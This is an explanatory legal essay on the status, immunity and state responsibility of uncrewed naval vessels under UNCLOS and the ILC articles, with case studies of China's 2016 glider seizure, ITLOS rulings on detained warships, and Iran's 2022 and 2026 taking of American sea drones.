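# Uncrewed Vessels and AI Agents: Legal Status, Responsibility and Immunity

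## Ships, warships and state responsibility: the basic rules

An uncrewed vessel is a surface or underwater craft with no one on board. An operator ashore or on another ship may steer it by radio, or its own software may choose its course and speed, and many craft can switch between the two. Navies use them to hunt mines and survey harbours. The legal scholar Petrig (2021) reports in *Unmanned offender and enforcer vessels and the multi-dimensional concept of 'ship'* that smugglers have used remote-controlled craft to move drugs in the Adriatic, and that since early 2017 Houthi rebels in Yemen have sent boats full of explosives at ships in the Red Sea.

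Most of the law that applies to uncrewed vessels predates them. The main treaty is the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which divides the sea into zones and sets out what states may do in each. In the territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, the coastal state is sovereign, though foreign ships may pass through. In the exclusive economic zone, out to 200 nautical miles, it has rights over fish, seabed minerals and other resources. No state is sovereign over the high seas, which lie beyond that zone. The United States never joined the convention but treats many of its provisions as customary international law, as *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025) explains. Customary rules bind states because states follow them and accept that they must.

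Suppose a navy's five-metre survey boat, working alone on the high seas, rams a foreign trawler. The collision raises four legal questions: status (whether the boat is a ship, a warship or just a piece of equipment), attribution (whose act the collision was), liability (who has to pay for the trawler) and immunity (whether the boat is protected from action by another state's coastguard or courts).

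Each of these questions has to be answered separately. The boat may well be a ship without being a warship. The collision is the state's act because the navy is part of the state. Whether the state owes the trawler's owner anything depends on whether the navy broke a rule, or on what the navy's own national law lets an injured foreigner claim. Even if it does, no foreign coastguard may take the boat as security. If a private survey company operated the same hull with the same software, the boat would be just as much a ship, but the collision would no longer be any state's act, the company or its insurer would pay, and a court in the next port might be able to arrest the boat.

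### A treaty written for crews

UNCLOS ("The World and Japan" Database, 1982) does not define "ship" or "vessel", and its drafters used the two words interchangeably. The international collision regulations cover every watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, covers vessels of any type operating in the marine environment. Commander Caroline Tuckett, the Royal Navy's lead legal adviser on international law, said in evidence for the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *UNCLOS* (2021) that she had counted 13 definitions of "ship" before she stopped counting. None of the Canadian, New Zealand or American definitions that Fletcher and colleagues collect requires a crew. Whether very small craft qualify is also disputed, as became clear in 2016 when China seized an American underwater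 glider.

The convention nonetheless assumes throughout that ships have people on board. Article 98 obliges every state to make "the master of a ship" help persons in distress. Article 111, on pursuing a foreign ship beyond coastal waters, requires a signal to stop that the ship can see or hear, so "ship" there has to mean the people on the bridge. Article 101 defines piracy as violence by "the crew or the passengers of a private ship". On an ordinary reading, someone who steers an armed boat from shore is neither. A further clause, on knowingly taking part in operating a pirate ship, might cover that person, but only if the boat already counts as a pirate ship.

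Petrig distinguishes three things the convention's drafters meant by "ship". Sometimes the word means a piece of movable property, as when a warship's officers board a ship under Article 110. In other places it stands for the flag state or for human beings. A ship with no one aboard causes little difficulty under the first meaning but a good deal under the last. She concludes that the convention cannot accommodate uncrewed vessels "without further ado", and that the rules on jurisdiction are the worst affected.

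Tuckett is less concerned. She relies on Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which states interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words and in light of its object and purpose. The purposes of UNCLOS include freedom of navigation and accountability for those who use it, and in her view new technology changes neither. Where a rule assumes a human body, the Royal Navy applies what it calls the principle of equivalence. For example, the collision regulations require a lookout "by sight and hearing", so the navy will certify a craft only if its software keeps watch at least as well as a person on the bridge would.

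Petrig and Tuckett differ partly because they are considering different situations. Petrig writes about crime, where the law assumes that an officer and a suspect will meet at sea. Tuckett speaks mainly for a navy that wants passage rights and immunity for its own boats and has good reason to accept responsibility for them. When the committee asked her about stopping someone else's uncrewed vessel, her position was much closer to Petrig's. She said that a boarding ship first hails the master by radio, and she had no clear answer for what to do when nobody is on the bridge.

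### Flags and warships

A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly. Under Article 91, each state sets its own conditions for granting that right, must issue documents to the ships it accepts, and must have a "genuine link" with them. Under Article 92, a ship sails under one flag only and, except where treaties expressly provide otherwise, is subject on the high seas to the exclusive jurisdiction of the flag state. A ship that switches between two flags for convenience may be treated as having no nationality, which is one of the few grounds on which Article 110 allows a foreign warship to board.

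Article 94 lists the duties that come with exclusive jurisdiction. The flag state must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships. It must keep a register of them, though it may leave out those too small for the general international regulations, and it must hold an inquiry when one of its ships causes serious harm to foreigners or their ships on the high seas. It must also ensure that each ship "is in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications, and that the crew is appropriate "in qualification and numbers" for the type of ship and its equipment.

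The wording may allow an uncrewed ship to meet these requirements. The drafters required charts and instruments to be "on board", but required only that the ship be in the charge of a master. For a vessel built to run without a crew, an appropriate number of crew could be read as zero, though that is a bold reading. Applying the rules in practice is harder. Fletcher and colleagues report that international law has as yet no clear finding that a remote operator may count as the master. Tuckett raised the case of a vessel registered in one country and operated from another. The flag state has jurisdiction over the ship, but it may need the other country's police to reach the operator.

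The convention does define "warship". Under Article 29, the ship must belong to a state's armed forces, bear the external marks of its nationality, be commanded by a commissioned officer whose name is in the service list, and be manned by a crew under regular armed forces discipline. Ronzitti, in a study of military uses of the sea, traces this definition to the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, so its drafters had the ships of the 1950s in mind. How the last two conditions apply to a sea drone is disputed. This matters because warships have rights that private ships lack, including the right to board suspect vessels on the high seas, which they share only with military aircraft and clearly marked government craft authorized to do so.

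### Immunity has more than one door

Under Article 95 of the United Nations convention, a warship on the high seas is completely immune from the jurisdiction of every state except its flag state. Article 96 gives the same immunity to ships that a state owns or operates and uses "only on government non-commercial service". A naval survey boat that is not a warship because it fails the crew condition in Article 29 can therefore still be immune, provided it is a ship. Both articles also apply in the exclusive economic zone, because Article 58 extends the high-seas rules to it where they are compatible with the coastal state's rights.

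The United Kingdom took this second route. Tuckett told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that in 2021 the UK put 23 vessels with some form of autonomous capability on its defence shipping register as government vessels on non-commercial service. She said registration secures passage rights and immunity, and shows every other state and mariner that the craft is British, with a line of accountability back to the Royal Navy. She added that Britain regards even its unregistered equipment as immune, because the state owns and operates it. That claim does not rest on Article 96, which applies to ships.

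Article 96 applies to state ships "used only on government non-commercial service", so a state-owned boat that spends part of its time surveying for a paying oil company would have trouble qualifying.

In the territorial sea, Article 32 preserves the immunities of warships and non-commercial government ships, subject to Articles 30 and 31. Under Article 30, the coastal state may order a warship that ignores its laws on passage to leave at once. Under Article 31, the flag state bears international responsibility for loss or damage that a warship or non-commercial government ship causes the coastal state by breaking those laws or other international rules. The coastal state may not arrest the ship, but it may claim compensation from the flag state. Article 236 exempts warships and other state vessels on non-commercial service from the convention's environmental provisions, but each state must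 ensure that its vessels act consistently with those provisions as far as is reasonable and practicable.

### When conduct is the act of a state

To decide whether an act counts as a state's, lawyers look beyond the law of the sea to the general articles on state responsibility. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, adopted them on 3 August 2001, and the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces the text. The articles are not a treaty, but the General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) counts 154 instances, up to January 2010, in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the articles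 or to the Commission's commentary.

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is both attributable to it and in breach of one of its international obligations. Attribution alone therefore does not make conduct unlawful. The naval boat's collision is the state's act even if the trawler was wholly to blame. The Commission added that there is no general requirement of fault or damage. Intention matters only if the particular obligation requires it; otherwise "it is only the act of a State that matters".

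Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank, and this includes provincial and local bodies. A ministry or agency may be a separate legal person in domestic law, but international law treats it as part of the state. Article 5 extends the rule to bodies outside the government that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity. A private firm with statutory power to police a harbour would fall under Article 5 while its boats are on patrol, but not while they carry out a commercial survey.

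Private conduct is otherwise not attributed to the state. The main exception is Article 8, under which a person or group counts as acting for the state if they are in fact following its instructions, or if it directs or controls what they do. Mačák, who applies the article to cyber operations, reads instructions, direction and control as three separate tests, any one of which is enough. Courts have disagreed about how much control is needed. The International Court of Justice, in its 1986 judgment on American support for the Nicaraguan contras, required effective control over the particular operations. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 1999 *Tadić* judgment, accepted overall control of an organised armed group. Under the stricter test, giving sea drones to a militia and letting it choose the targets would not by itself make the militia's attacks acts of the state.

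Under Article 11, conduct can also become attributable to a state after the event, to the extent that the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The standard example is Tehran in 1979, where militants seized the American embassy and Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation.

A state can also be responsible for an omission. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and gave no warning, and this did not depend on Albania having laid them. A state that knows a private group is launching armed drones from its beaches may be in much the same position. Drones found off Indonesia and Greece raised the questions of what a state owes once it is responsible and which excuses it may plead.

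### Degrees of autonomy

None of these articles was written with self-steering boats in mind, and "autonomous" covers very different arrangements. Under remote control, a person sets the vessel's course and speed from a distance. Under supervised autonomy, software steers while a person watches and can take over. Under full autonomy, software carries out the task with nobody able to step in.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, works with four degrees, which Tuckett set out for the committee:

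| Degree | Who steers | People on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crew, with some automated systems | Yes |
| 2 | Remote operator | Yes |
| 3 | Remote operator | No |
| 4 | Software | No |

Supervised autonomy has no row of its own, though many working craft probably belong there. Petrig also notes that autonomy has a scope (how many tasks the system handles alone, such as navigation or mooring) as well as a level (how independently it handles each). One boat can also move up and down the scale within an afternoon. Tuckett said the Royal Navy could drive its experimental boat MADFOX away from the jetty by remote control and then switch it to degree 4 to search an area by itself. When she gave evidence, the navy had run it only in degree 3, after more than a year of preparation. If legal status depended on the mode, it would change during the trip with no outward sign, which is a good reason to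 tie status to the craft and its register.

### Why the software's independence is not a defence

If the naval survey boat was in degree 4 when it hit the trawler, nobody in the navy chose the course that led to the collision. The government might argue that it cannot be held responsible for a manoeuvre that no official ordered.

The argument is mistaken about why the law does not attribute private conduct to the state. The Commission's stated reason is respect for "the autonomy of persons acting on their own account". An uncrewed boat is property that a state organ put to sea, so it cannot act on its own account. The relevant conduct is that of the naval personnel who chose the software, decided how far to test it and deployed it among fishing boats. All of that is conduct of a state organ under Article 4.

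A state also remains responsible when its boat departs from its programming. Under Article 7, the conduct of an organ is still the state's even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The commentary extracted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *International Law Commission Report* draws the same rule from the law of war, under which a party is responsible for everything its armed forces do, including acts against orders. If a state is responsible for an officer who disobeys orders, it would be odd for a software fault to release it. Naval mines, which nobody steers, are an old precedent. The Commission pointed out that under a 1907 Hague convention, a neutral state that lays mines off its coast without giving the required notice is responsible.

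This reasoning still has weak points. One is the Commission's premise that a state acts only through people, so every act of the state must involve something that a person did or failed to do. The event must be "sufficiently connected" to that conduct, but the Commission did not say how close the connection must be. A collision on the morning of the launch is an easy case. A collision after ten months at sea, when a contractor has since updated the craft's software, is harder, though the update is itself a person's act.

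Attribution also depends on whether the software is treated as a tool or as something like an agent. If it is a tool, Article 4 applies and the vessel's conduct remains attributable to the state. A lawyer who treats it as an agent will turn to Article 8, which covers a "person or group of persons" and makes attribution depend on instructions or control. Full autonomy would then look like the absence of control, and the state that supervised least would have the best defence. That is reason enough to treat the software as a tool, though the text of the articles doesn't compel it.

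Even when conduct is attributable to a state, a claim can fail because Article 2 also requires a breach of an international obligation. Some obligations depend on what officials knew or intended, and others require only reasonable care. A navy that tested its software thoroughly could accept that a collision was its act but deny any breach. According to the United Nations commentary, these standards come from the particular obligation, not from the rules on attribution.

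Hijacking most clearly breaks the link between a vessel's conduct and the state. If an outsider takes over the survey boat's controls, the steering is no longer the navy's conduct, though a failure to secure them may be. The nearest provision in UNCLOS is Article 102, under which piracy by a warship whose crew has mutinied and taken control counts as piracy by a private ship (text in "The World and Japan" Database). Extending that to a remote takeover would be an analogy, since the article covers only mutiny by a crew.

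Attribution also has to be proved. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held in 1987 that a claimant must "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". On a crewed ship, a boarding party can question the master and inspect the papers. Tuckett told the committee that a party boarding an unmarked, unregistered boat adrift on the high seas may not even know who owns it.

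## China's seizure of an American underwater glider, 2016

On 15 December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea. Beijing said its sailors had found an object they could not identify. *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles* (Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy) describes this as the first diplomatic incident over an uncrewed vessel, and several later legal studies open with it.

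This kind of underwater glider has no propeller. It sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings convert part of that movement into forward travel. The seized glider was three metres long, according to *Trump's drone tweet 'inaccurate'* (Zhang, 2016). It measured the water's temperature and salinity and the speed of sound in it. Oceanographers routinely collect such data, and navies want them because these properties affect how well sonar can find a submarine.

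### From seizure to return

The USNS Bowditch, an unarmed US Navy survey ship, was recovering two gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay, inside the exclusive economic zone of the Philippines, when a Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and picked up one of them. *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone* (Fravel, 2016) identifies the Chinese ship as ASR-510. *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016) quotes Captain Jeff Davis, a Pentagon spokesman, on what followed. Davis said everything happened within 500 yards, and the Bowditch radioed the Chinese ship and repeatedly demanded the glider back. By his account, the Chinese ship ignored the demands and, as it sailed off, announced, "We are returning to normal operations."

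The Pentagon protested publicly the next day. On 17 December China agreed to return the glider. Fortune's *China to Return Seized US Drone* (2016) reported that China also complained that Washington was "hyping up" the matter. Donald Trump, then president-elect, wrote on Twitter that China had stolen the drone and could keep it. Hua Chunying, a spokeswoman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, replied, "We don't like the word 'steal.'" On 20 December, local time, the same Chinese ship handed the glider to the destroyer USS Mustin near the site of the seizure.

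Neither government changed its position afterwards. DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016), issued when the glider was returned, still described it as "unlawfully seized". According to Zhang's *US criticism of drone retrieval 'unreasonable'* (2016), Hua called the American criticism "unreasonable" and blamed American surveillance for the incident.

### What each government claimed

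Cook had called the glider "a sovereign immune vessel of the United States" in his first statement, claiming both that it was a vessel and that it had immunity. Davis added that the glider was clearly marked.

The Chinese claims were mostly about facts. According to Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016), the Defence Ministry's spokesman, Yang Yujun, said that a naval lifeboat had "located an unidentified device". He said that the crew examined it to protect passing ships and found that it was American, and that the ministry had decided to return it. Yang separately demanded an end to American reconnaissance and military surveys "within Chinese waters", but he did not say that the glider had broken any rule.

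Yang also did not claim the waters where the drone was taken. Xinhua reported in English that China had captured it "in its waters". The Diplomat's *China Says Will Hand Over Captured US Drone* (2016) attributed those words to the news agency and noted that Yang, in Chinese, had referred only to the "relevant waters of the South China Sea". Fravel notes that Beijing has a standard phrase for waters under its jurisdiction and that the ministry did not use it. The drone was taken east of the nine-dash line, which China draws on its maps around most of the sea. The site is within 200 nautical miles of Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China and the Philippines both claim, but earlier in 2016 an arbitral tribunal had found that the shoal was a rock, with a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and no exclusive economic zone.

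Ku (2016), in *The Nonexistent Legal Basis for China's Seizure of the U.S. Navy's Drone*, argues that even if China had an economic zone where the glider was seized and could exclude foreign military surveillance from it, the proper step would have been to warn the Bowditch and tell it to stop or leave. China claims that coastal states have this right, which the United States rejects. China's position on surveillance does not allow it to seize a government vessel.

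China avoided these difficulties by describing the glider as an object it had found. The Diplomat's *China Creates Version of US Drone Seizure to Maintain the Status Quo* (2016) argues that a legal justification would have set a precedent that China would have had to defend and the United States to challenge. The article describes the Chinese account as false but argues that the United States should welcome it. As a result of that account, the two governments never argued about the same question, and academic lawyers were left to work out whether the glider was a ship and whether that mattered.

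### Is a three-metre glider a ship?

Lawyers on both sides agree that the glider was not a warship. In *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea*, Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), both of the US Naval War College, accept that a craft without a crew does not meet the definition of a warship in Article 29 of UNCLOS. This point has larger consequences for armed sea drones. The two sides disagree about whether the glider belonged to the other protected class, government ships on non-commercial service. Only a ship can belong to that class, and UNCLOS does not define "ship".

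Kraska and Pedrozo fill the gap by drawing on other treaties and looking at what the craft is and does. They cite the London Dumping Convention, which covers waste disposal at sea, and the collision regulations, and conclude that "vessel" includes even expendable instruments. They add that size, means of propulsion and human control have never been part of the definition.

The dumping convention and the collision regulations give weaker support than claimed for treating the glider as a vessel. The dumping convention defines "vessels and aircraft" together as "waterborne or airborne craft of any type whatsoever", so it does not show what separates a vessel from anything else that floats or flies. The collision regulations make transportation the test, which gave Chinese commentators their best argument. In *The US Underwater Drone is not Entitled to Sovereign Immunity*, Yan (2016) replied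 that the US Navy uses such gliders for reconnaissance and submarine warfare, never for transport, and that the glider should be called a "machine," "robot" or "military device", with no immunity. Mark Valencia, an adjunct scholar at the same Chinese research institute, makes the same point in The Diplomat and adds that the American statutory definition of a vessel has also depended on transportation since 1873.

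Yan's test also has a flaw. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, explain that each treaty defines a ship for its own purpose. The pollution treaties define it broadly because they aim to limit pollution. The collision regulations govern surface traffic and do not cover submerged submarines, yet nobody thinks a submarine stops being a ship when it dives. A definition that excludes submerged submarines cannot be used to decide which underwater craft have immunity.

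Schmitt and Goddard reach no verdict themselves. Like Petrig, they see that the wording of UNCLOS assumes a crew, but they think its purpose could point the other way, and they call any firm conclusion premature. (They also mistake the device for a wave glider, which works at the surface. Their legal reasoning mostly survives the error, though the collision regulations fit a surface craft better.)

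Veal and colleagues think the search for an international definition is misguided. They argue that the conditions a flag state may set under Article 91 include whether the craft counts as a ship under its own law, and that once the state decides it does, other states must accept the decision. Under this formal test, the craft's appearance does not matter.

Veal and colleagues argue that the meaning of "ship" could expand to include drones, even though the negotiators of 1982 were not thinking of them. They cite a 2009 judgment of the International Court of Justice on an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica navigation rights on a river "for the purposes of commerce". The court held that "commerce" now included tourism, because the parties had used a general word in a treaty of unlimited duration. Veal and colleagues add that states have expressly excluded small craft when they wanted to, as many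 shipping conventions do by setting a minimum tonnage.

Under the formal test, whether the glider is a ship depends on national law, which varies. In the Netherlands almost any man-made structure designed to float may be a ship. German courts require "more than insignificant size" and a hollow hull, which would probably exclude a three-metre glider. In the United Kingdom a ship is a vessel "used in navigation", and an English court has held that it need not carry people or goods. The American rule is less helpful to the American position. In a 2013 case about a floating home, the Supreme Court considered whether a reasonable observer would think the structure was designed, to a practical degree, for carrying people or things over water. Veal and colleagues expect some uncrewed craft to fail that test. A glider that carries only its own sensors is likely to be one of them.

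The United States could reply that a statute on domestic lawsuits does not govern how its navy classifies equipment. But the navy's classification was not settled either. Schmitt and Goddard report that the 2007 edition of the navy's legal handbook called uncrewed systems "other naval craft". They expected the 2017 edition to add the word "vessels". In December 2016, the day after the seizure, a press secretary called the glider a vessel.

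This is a weakness, because the merit of a formal test is that a foreign captain can find out a craft's legal status beforehand. Britain makes this possible by registering its naval craft, but a label announced after the event comes too late. The formal test is still the better of the two approaches, since it gives each craft one status regardless of which treaty a lawyer cites, but the United States had done little by 2016 to benefit from it.

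One article of UNCLOS gives some support to the US position. Article 20 requires submarines "and other underwater vehicles" to surface and show their flag during innocent passage, and it appears under the heading "Rules applicable to all ships". Veal and colleagues read this as a sign that the drafters regarded underwater vehicles as ships, though they acknowledge doubts about how much a heading should affect interpretation.

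### Immunity without being a ship

The American claim to immunity does not depend on the glider being a vessel. The US Navy's handbook describes uncrewed craft on exclusively government, non-commercial service as "sovereign immune craft", whatever platform launched them. Schmitt and Goddard take the word "craft" to mean that Washington is relying on the immunity of state property in general, a principle they call "well-established, if poorly understood". UNCLOS leaves room for this principle by making key provisions subject to "other rules of international law". Schmitt and Goddard think the American position is sound, and Britain takes a similar position on its own unregistered equipment.

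The German navy's manual contains a narrower version, under which an uncrewed system shares the immunity of the ship that controls it. Schmitt and Goddard consider at least this version clear. It closely fits the seizure of December 2016, because the Bowditch was a government ship on non-commercial service and was about to lift the glider back on board. Calling the glider a "device", as Yan does, therefore does not support her conclusion. If it was a device belonging to the Bowditch, it was part of an immune ship's equipment, and another navy had no more right to take it than to take the ship's lifeboats.

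The narrow version would not protect a glider launched from a beach. Veal and colleagues doubt that legal status should depend on the launching platform, since operators can launch the same craft from a ship or from land. The broad version covers both cases, but it raises Valencia's question of whether immunity extends to every piece of equipment that a state vessel deploys. If it does, a bottle-sized drifting sensor has the same protection from seizure as a survey ship.

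Immunity as property may prevent a foreign navy from taking the glider, but unlike ship status, it gives no right to pass through another state's territorial sea. A navy that wants its craft to use straits and coastal waters still has reason to insist that they are ships.

A simpler argument against the seizure does not depend on the glider's legal status or immunity. Nobody disputes that states may operate equipment on and under the high seas, and Kraska and Pedrozo point out that states using those waters, or another state's economic zone, must have "due regard" for each other's activities. Veal and colleagues find it unclear whether a state has exclusive jurisdiction over a device as it has over a ship, and they warn that if it does not, any navy could interfere with such devices. But they suggest reading the boarding rules in Article 110 as a complete list, so that warships have no right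 to visit or inspect other kinds of craft. On that reading, China had to name a rule that allowed its sailors to take the glider, and the only reason it gave was safety.

### The safety argument and the ship 500 yards away

Chinese commentators developed the safety argument further than their government did. *Uncharted Waters* (2016), William Yale's survey of their writing for The Navalist, cites a senior captain at China's National Defense University who accused the US Navy of "losing" the glider and said it could have struck a ship's bow or damaged a propeller. A researcher at Nanjing University described the seizure as carrying out duties under UNCLOS and the main treaty on safety of life at sea.

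Valencia cites Article 94 as the source of such a duty. But that article covers what a state must do about ships flying its own flag, and it gives no power to remove other people's equipment.

The Chinese crew did not need to lift the glider to learn who owned it, because the Bowditch's crew was telling them by radio. If the glider endangered traffic, the Bowditch was about to retrieve it. A wish to identify the glider also cannot explain why the Chinese ship sailed away with it and kept it for five days. The argument would have some force if no owner had been in sight, because an unlit object drifting in a shipping lane can be dangerous, and a crew that finds one may properly pick it up and ask whose it is.

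The word "losing" suggests salvage, the maritime rule under which someone who saves property in danger can claim a reward from its owner. The rescuer does not become the owner, and an owner on the scene can refuse help, as the Bowditch did. China asked for no reward.

The Chinese commentator Yin Zhuo, a retired rear admiral, gave a different motive. He said that China would track and salvage such devices in future, decrypt what they had recorded and judge the threat. Yale takes this as an admission that the navy wanted the data, but Yin was not speaking for the government. When reporters asked Hua whether the navy had taken the glider deliberately or dismantled it, she said she had no details beyond the Defence Ministry's, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Downplays S. China Sea Drone Incident*.

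The Philippines had a better-founded complaint than China did, and it was against both China and the United States. Foreign states need a coastal state's consent for marine scientific research in its exclusive economic zone, and Valencia argues that this rule may cover a glider launched there. The Philippine defence secretary, Delfin Lorenzana, called the presence of both navies unauthorized. American officials described the data being collected as "scientific", which did not help their case. Kraska and Pedrozo class the survey as a military activity, which in the American view needs no consent. If the research rule had applied, the Philippines could have protested to the United States, but China would have gained no right to the glider.

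### Why no court decided the matter

International courts can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted their jurisdiction. UNCLOS has compulsory procedures, but the United States is not a party and cannot use them. Neither country accepts the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The two governments could have agreed to submit this one case, but neither had much reason to do so after China returned the glider.

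American membership of UNCLOS would not have been enough to bring the dispute before a tribunal without China's consent. Article 298 allows a party to exclude disputes about military activities, including those of government vessels on non-commercial service, from compulsory settlement, and China did so in 2006. Kraska and Pedrozo's reasoning would have worked against an American claim. To show that the Bowditch was exercising a high-seas freedom, they list the launch and recovery of military devices and the collection of military data among "military activities", the category that China has excluded.

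China's account would also have caused problems for China, because if its sailors were merely protecting shipping, their conduct looks much less like a military activity. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) has since had to distinguish military activities from other conduct in a case about crewed ships.

### Two cases about crewed naval ships

ITLOS has twice ordered a state to release foreign naval ships. Both were provisional measures, which protect a party's rights until an arbitral tribunal can hear the case. To grant them, the judges need to find only that the arbitrators would probably have jurisdiction and that the matter is urgent.

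The first ship was the *ARA Libertad*, an Argentine navy training frigate. It visited the Ghanaian port of Tema in October 2012 with Ghana's permission, and a Ghanaian court detained it at the request of an investor who held unpaid Argentine bonds. Argentina had excluded military activities from the treaty's compulsory dispute settlement procedures when it ratified UNCLOS. As ITLOS's *The "ARA Libertad" Case* (2012) sets out, Argentina withdrew that exclusion on 26 October and began proceedings against Ghana four days later.

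One difficulty for Argentina was that Article 32 preserves immunities that already exist in customary law but does not clearly create any, so a dispute over a warship's immunity might not concern UNCLOS. On 15 December 2012, exactly four years before the glider incident, the judges unanimously ordered Ghana to release the frigate "forthwith and unconditionally" (quoted by Dimri). The commentary *ITLOS order Ghana to release Argentine navy ship* calls the order unexpected because of the difficulty with Article 32. According to the CMI Database's summary, the judges reasoned that a warship expresses the sovereignty of its flag state and has immunity even in internal waters, which Ghana did not dispute.

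The second case began on 25 November 2018, when Russian coastguard ships stopped two Ukrainian gunboats and a naval tug near the Kerch Strait. They fired on one of the vessels, wounding three of its crew, and seized all three with the 24 men aboard. Russia charged the men with illegally crossing its border. Both states had excluded military activities, and Russia cited this when it declined to attend the hearing. In ITLOS's *Case Concerning the Detention of Three Ukrainian Naval Vessels* (2019), the judges looked at the nature of the operation and did not treat the use of naval ships as decisive. Russia had presented the arrests as enforcement of its border law, so the exclusion did not appear to apply. The Ukrainian rights group KHPG (2019) reported that the judges ordered the release of the ships and men by 19 votes to 1, with the Russian judge against.

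Ghana accepted that the *Libertad* was a warship, and Russia did not contest that the gunboats were warships and the tug a naval auxiliary. The tug matters most for uncrewed craft because the order protected it even though nobody called it a warship. A state whose survey drone counted as a ship could cite that precedent.

The main point in dispute would have been the glider's status, whereas Ghana and Russia conceded the status of the ships they detained. An applicant might still win an interim order, since the rights it claims need only be plausible at that stage, and *Game of Drones* (Bartlett, 2018) finds defensible arguments on both sides about whether drones are vessels. Urgency would be harder to show, because the judges in the Ukrainian case gave weight to the imprisonment of the servicemen, and losing a commercially available instrument causes a navy no comparable hardship.

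### What the return settled

China returned the glider on 20 December. Beijing had never claimed a right to keep the glider, and once it acknowledged that the glider was American, both governments acted on the basis that it should go back. This is some evidence that a navy may not keep another navy's identified equipment in peacetime. It is much weaker evidence that the glider had immunity, because China gave other reasons for everything it did.

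Schmitt and Goddard expect the status of uncrewed craft to depend on what states do and say about them. In 2016 the United States asserted that a glider is a vessel and China avoided the question, so the incident is evidence only of the American position.

Observers also disagreed about whether China would make similar seizures again. Fravel took the glider's quick return as a sign that the top leadership may not have approved the seizure, though he thought the seizure showed a new willingness to confront the US Navy outside the waters China claims. Yale was more worried and quoted Cao Weidong, a senior captain at the Chinese navy's research institute, who said the incident "lays down relevant operating standards" for similar events.

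Whichever of them is right, the absence of a crew makes another seizure more likely. Chinese ships had tried to drive the Bowditch out of the Yellow Sea in 2000 and 2002 without seizing it. Taking a glider sends a similar message with no sailors to injure or imprison. Valencia expected rivals to use drones in this way and proposed that Washington and Beijing negotiate voluntary guidelines, while Bartlett wanted a new convention or a code of conduct. When Iran began taking American sea drones in 2022, it too said it was removing a danger to shipping.

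## Iran's taking of American drones in 2022 and 2026

Iranian forces took three American surface drones in the late summer of 2022 and returned them all within a day. In September 2026 they took an American underwater vehicle, filmed it in close-up and kept it. The United States and Iran had gone to war between the two episodes, and a state at war may keep military property that it would have to return in peacetime. Taking enemy property in an armed conflict is called capture, while taking a foreign vessel in peacetime is called seizure.

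### Three Saildrones

The drones Iran took in 2022 were Saildrone Explorers, made by a company in Alameda, California. An Explorer is about seven metres long and five metres tall. Wind and solar power can keep it at sea for up to a year, and it carries radar, an all-round camera and a transmitter that identifies it to other ships. The US Navy's 5th Fleet, based in Bahrain, set up Task Force 59 in 2021 to bring such craft into use.

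Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular armed forces, made the first seizure on the night of 29–30 August 2022, when their support ship Shahid Baziar took a Saildrone in tow in the Persian Gulf. The patrol ship USS Thunderbolt and a helicopter closed in, and the Iranians released the drone about four hours later, according to The Iran Primer.

Iran's regular navy took the drones in the second encounter. According to *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022), from NAVCENT, the US Navy's command for the Middle East, the 5th Fleet saw the frigate Jamaran lifting two Saildrones out of the Red Sea at about 2 p.m. on 1 September. Two American destroyers nearby each launched a helicopter, stayed with the frigate through the night and negotiated by radio. The Iranians released the drones at 8 a.m. the next day. Nobody fired a shot in either encounter.

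The two Red Sea drones came back without their cameras. An American official could not say whether Iranian sailors had removed the cameras or they had fallen off. Farzin Nadimi, who studies Iran's armed forces, writes in the Washington Institute's *Iranian Seizures Raise Questions About Unmanned Maritime Operations* that the satellite communication gear was also missing, which left the drones almost useless. If the Iranian crew removed this equipment, Iran owed compensation for it even though it returned the drones.

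Both seizures were acts of the Iranian state. General Kenneth McKenzie, who then headed US Central Command, had said in 2021 that the Guards' harassment of American ships often came from local commanders and not from the leadership. That may be true, but under Articles 4 and 7 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even when an officer exceeds his orders. Iran's chief of staff also endorsed the seizures within days.

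### Danger to shipping, again

Iranian officials, like Chinese officials after the 2016 glider seizure, said their crews had been protecting shipping. They said the Saildrone in the Gulf had lost contact with its operators and drifted into a busy shipping lane, and that they had released it only after briefing the Americans on safety. Iran at first denied taking anything in the Red Sea. Its navy, quoted by Crisis Group, then said that the frigate had found the craft "abandoned" and stopped them to prevent accidents and "possible terrorist incidents".

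NAVCENT replied that the Red Sea drones were unarmed, were taking unclassified photographs in an assigned patrol area at least four nautical miles from the nearest traffic lane, and had been in the region for more than 200 days without incident. This answers the Red Sea claim well but does not cover the Gulf. For the Gulf, Nadimi calls the story of a drifting drone highly improbable, citing the record of this type of drone, which includes a 2019 voyage of 22,000 kilometres around Antarctica. That record makes a breakdown unlikely but does not rule one out.

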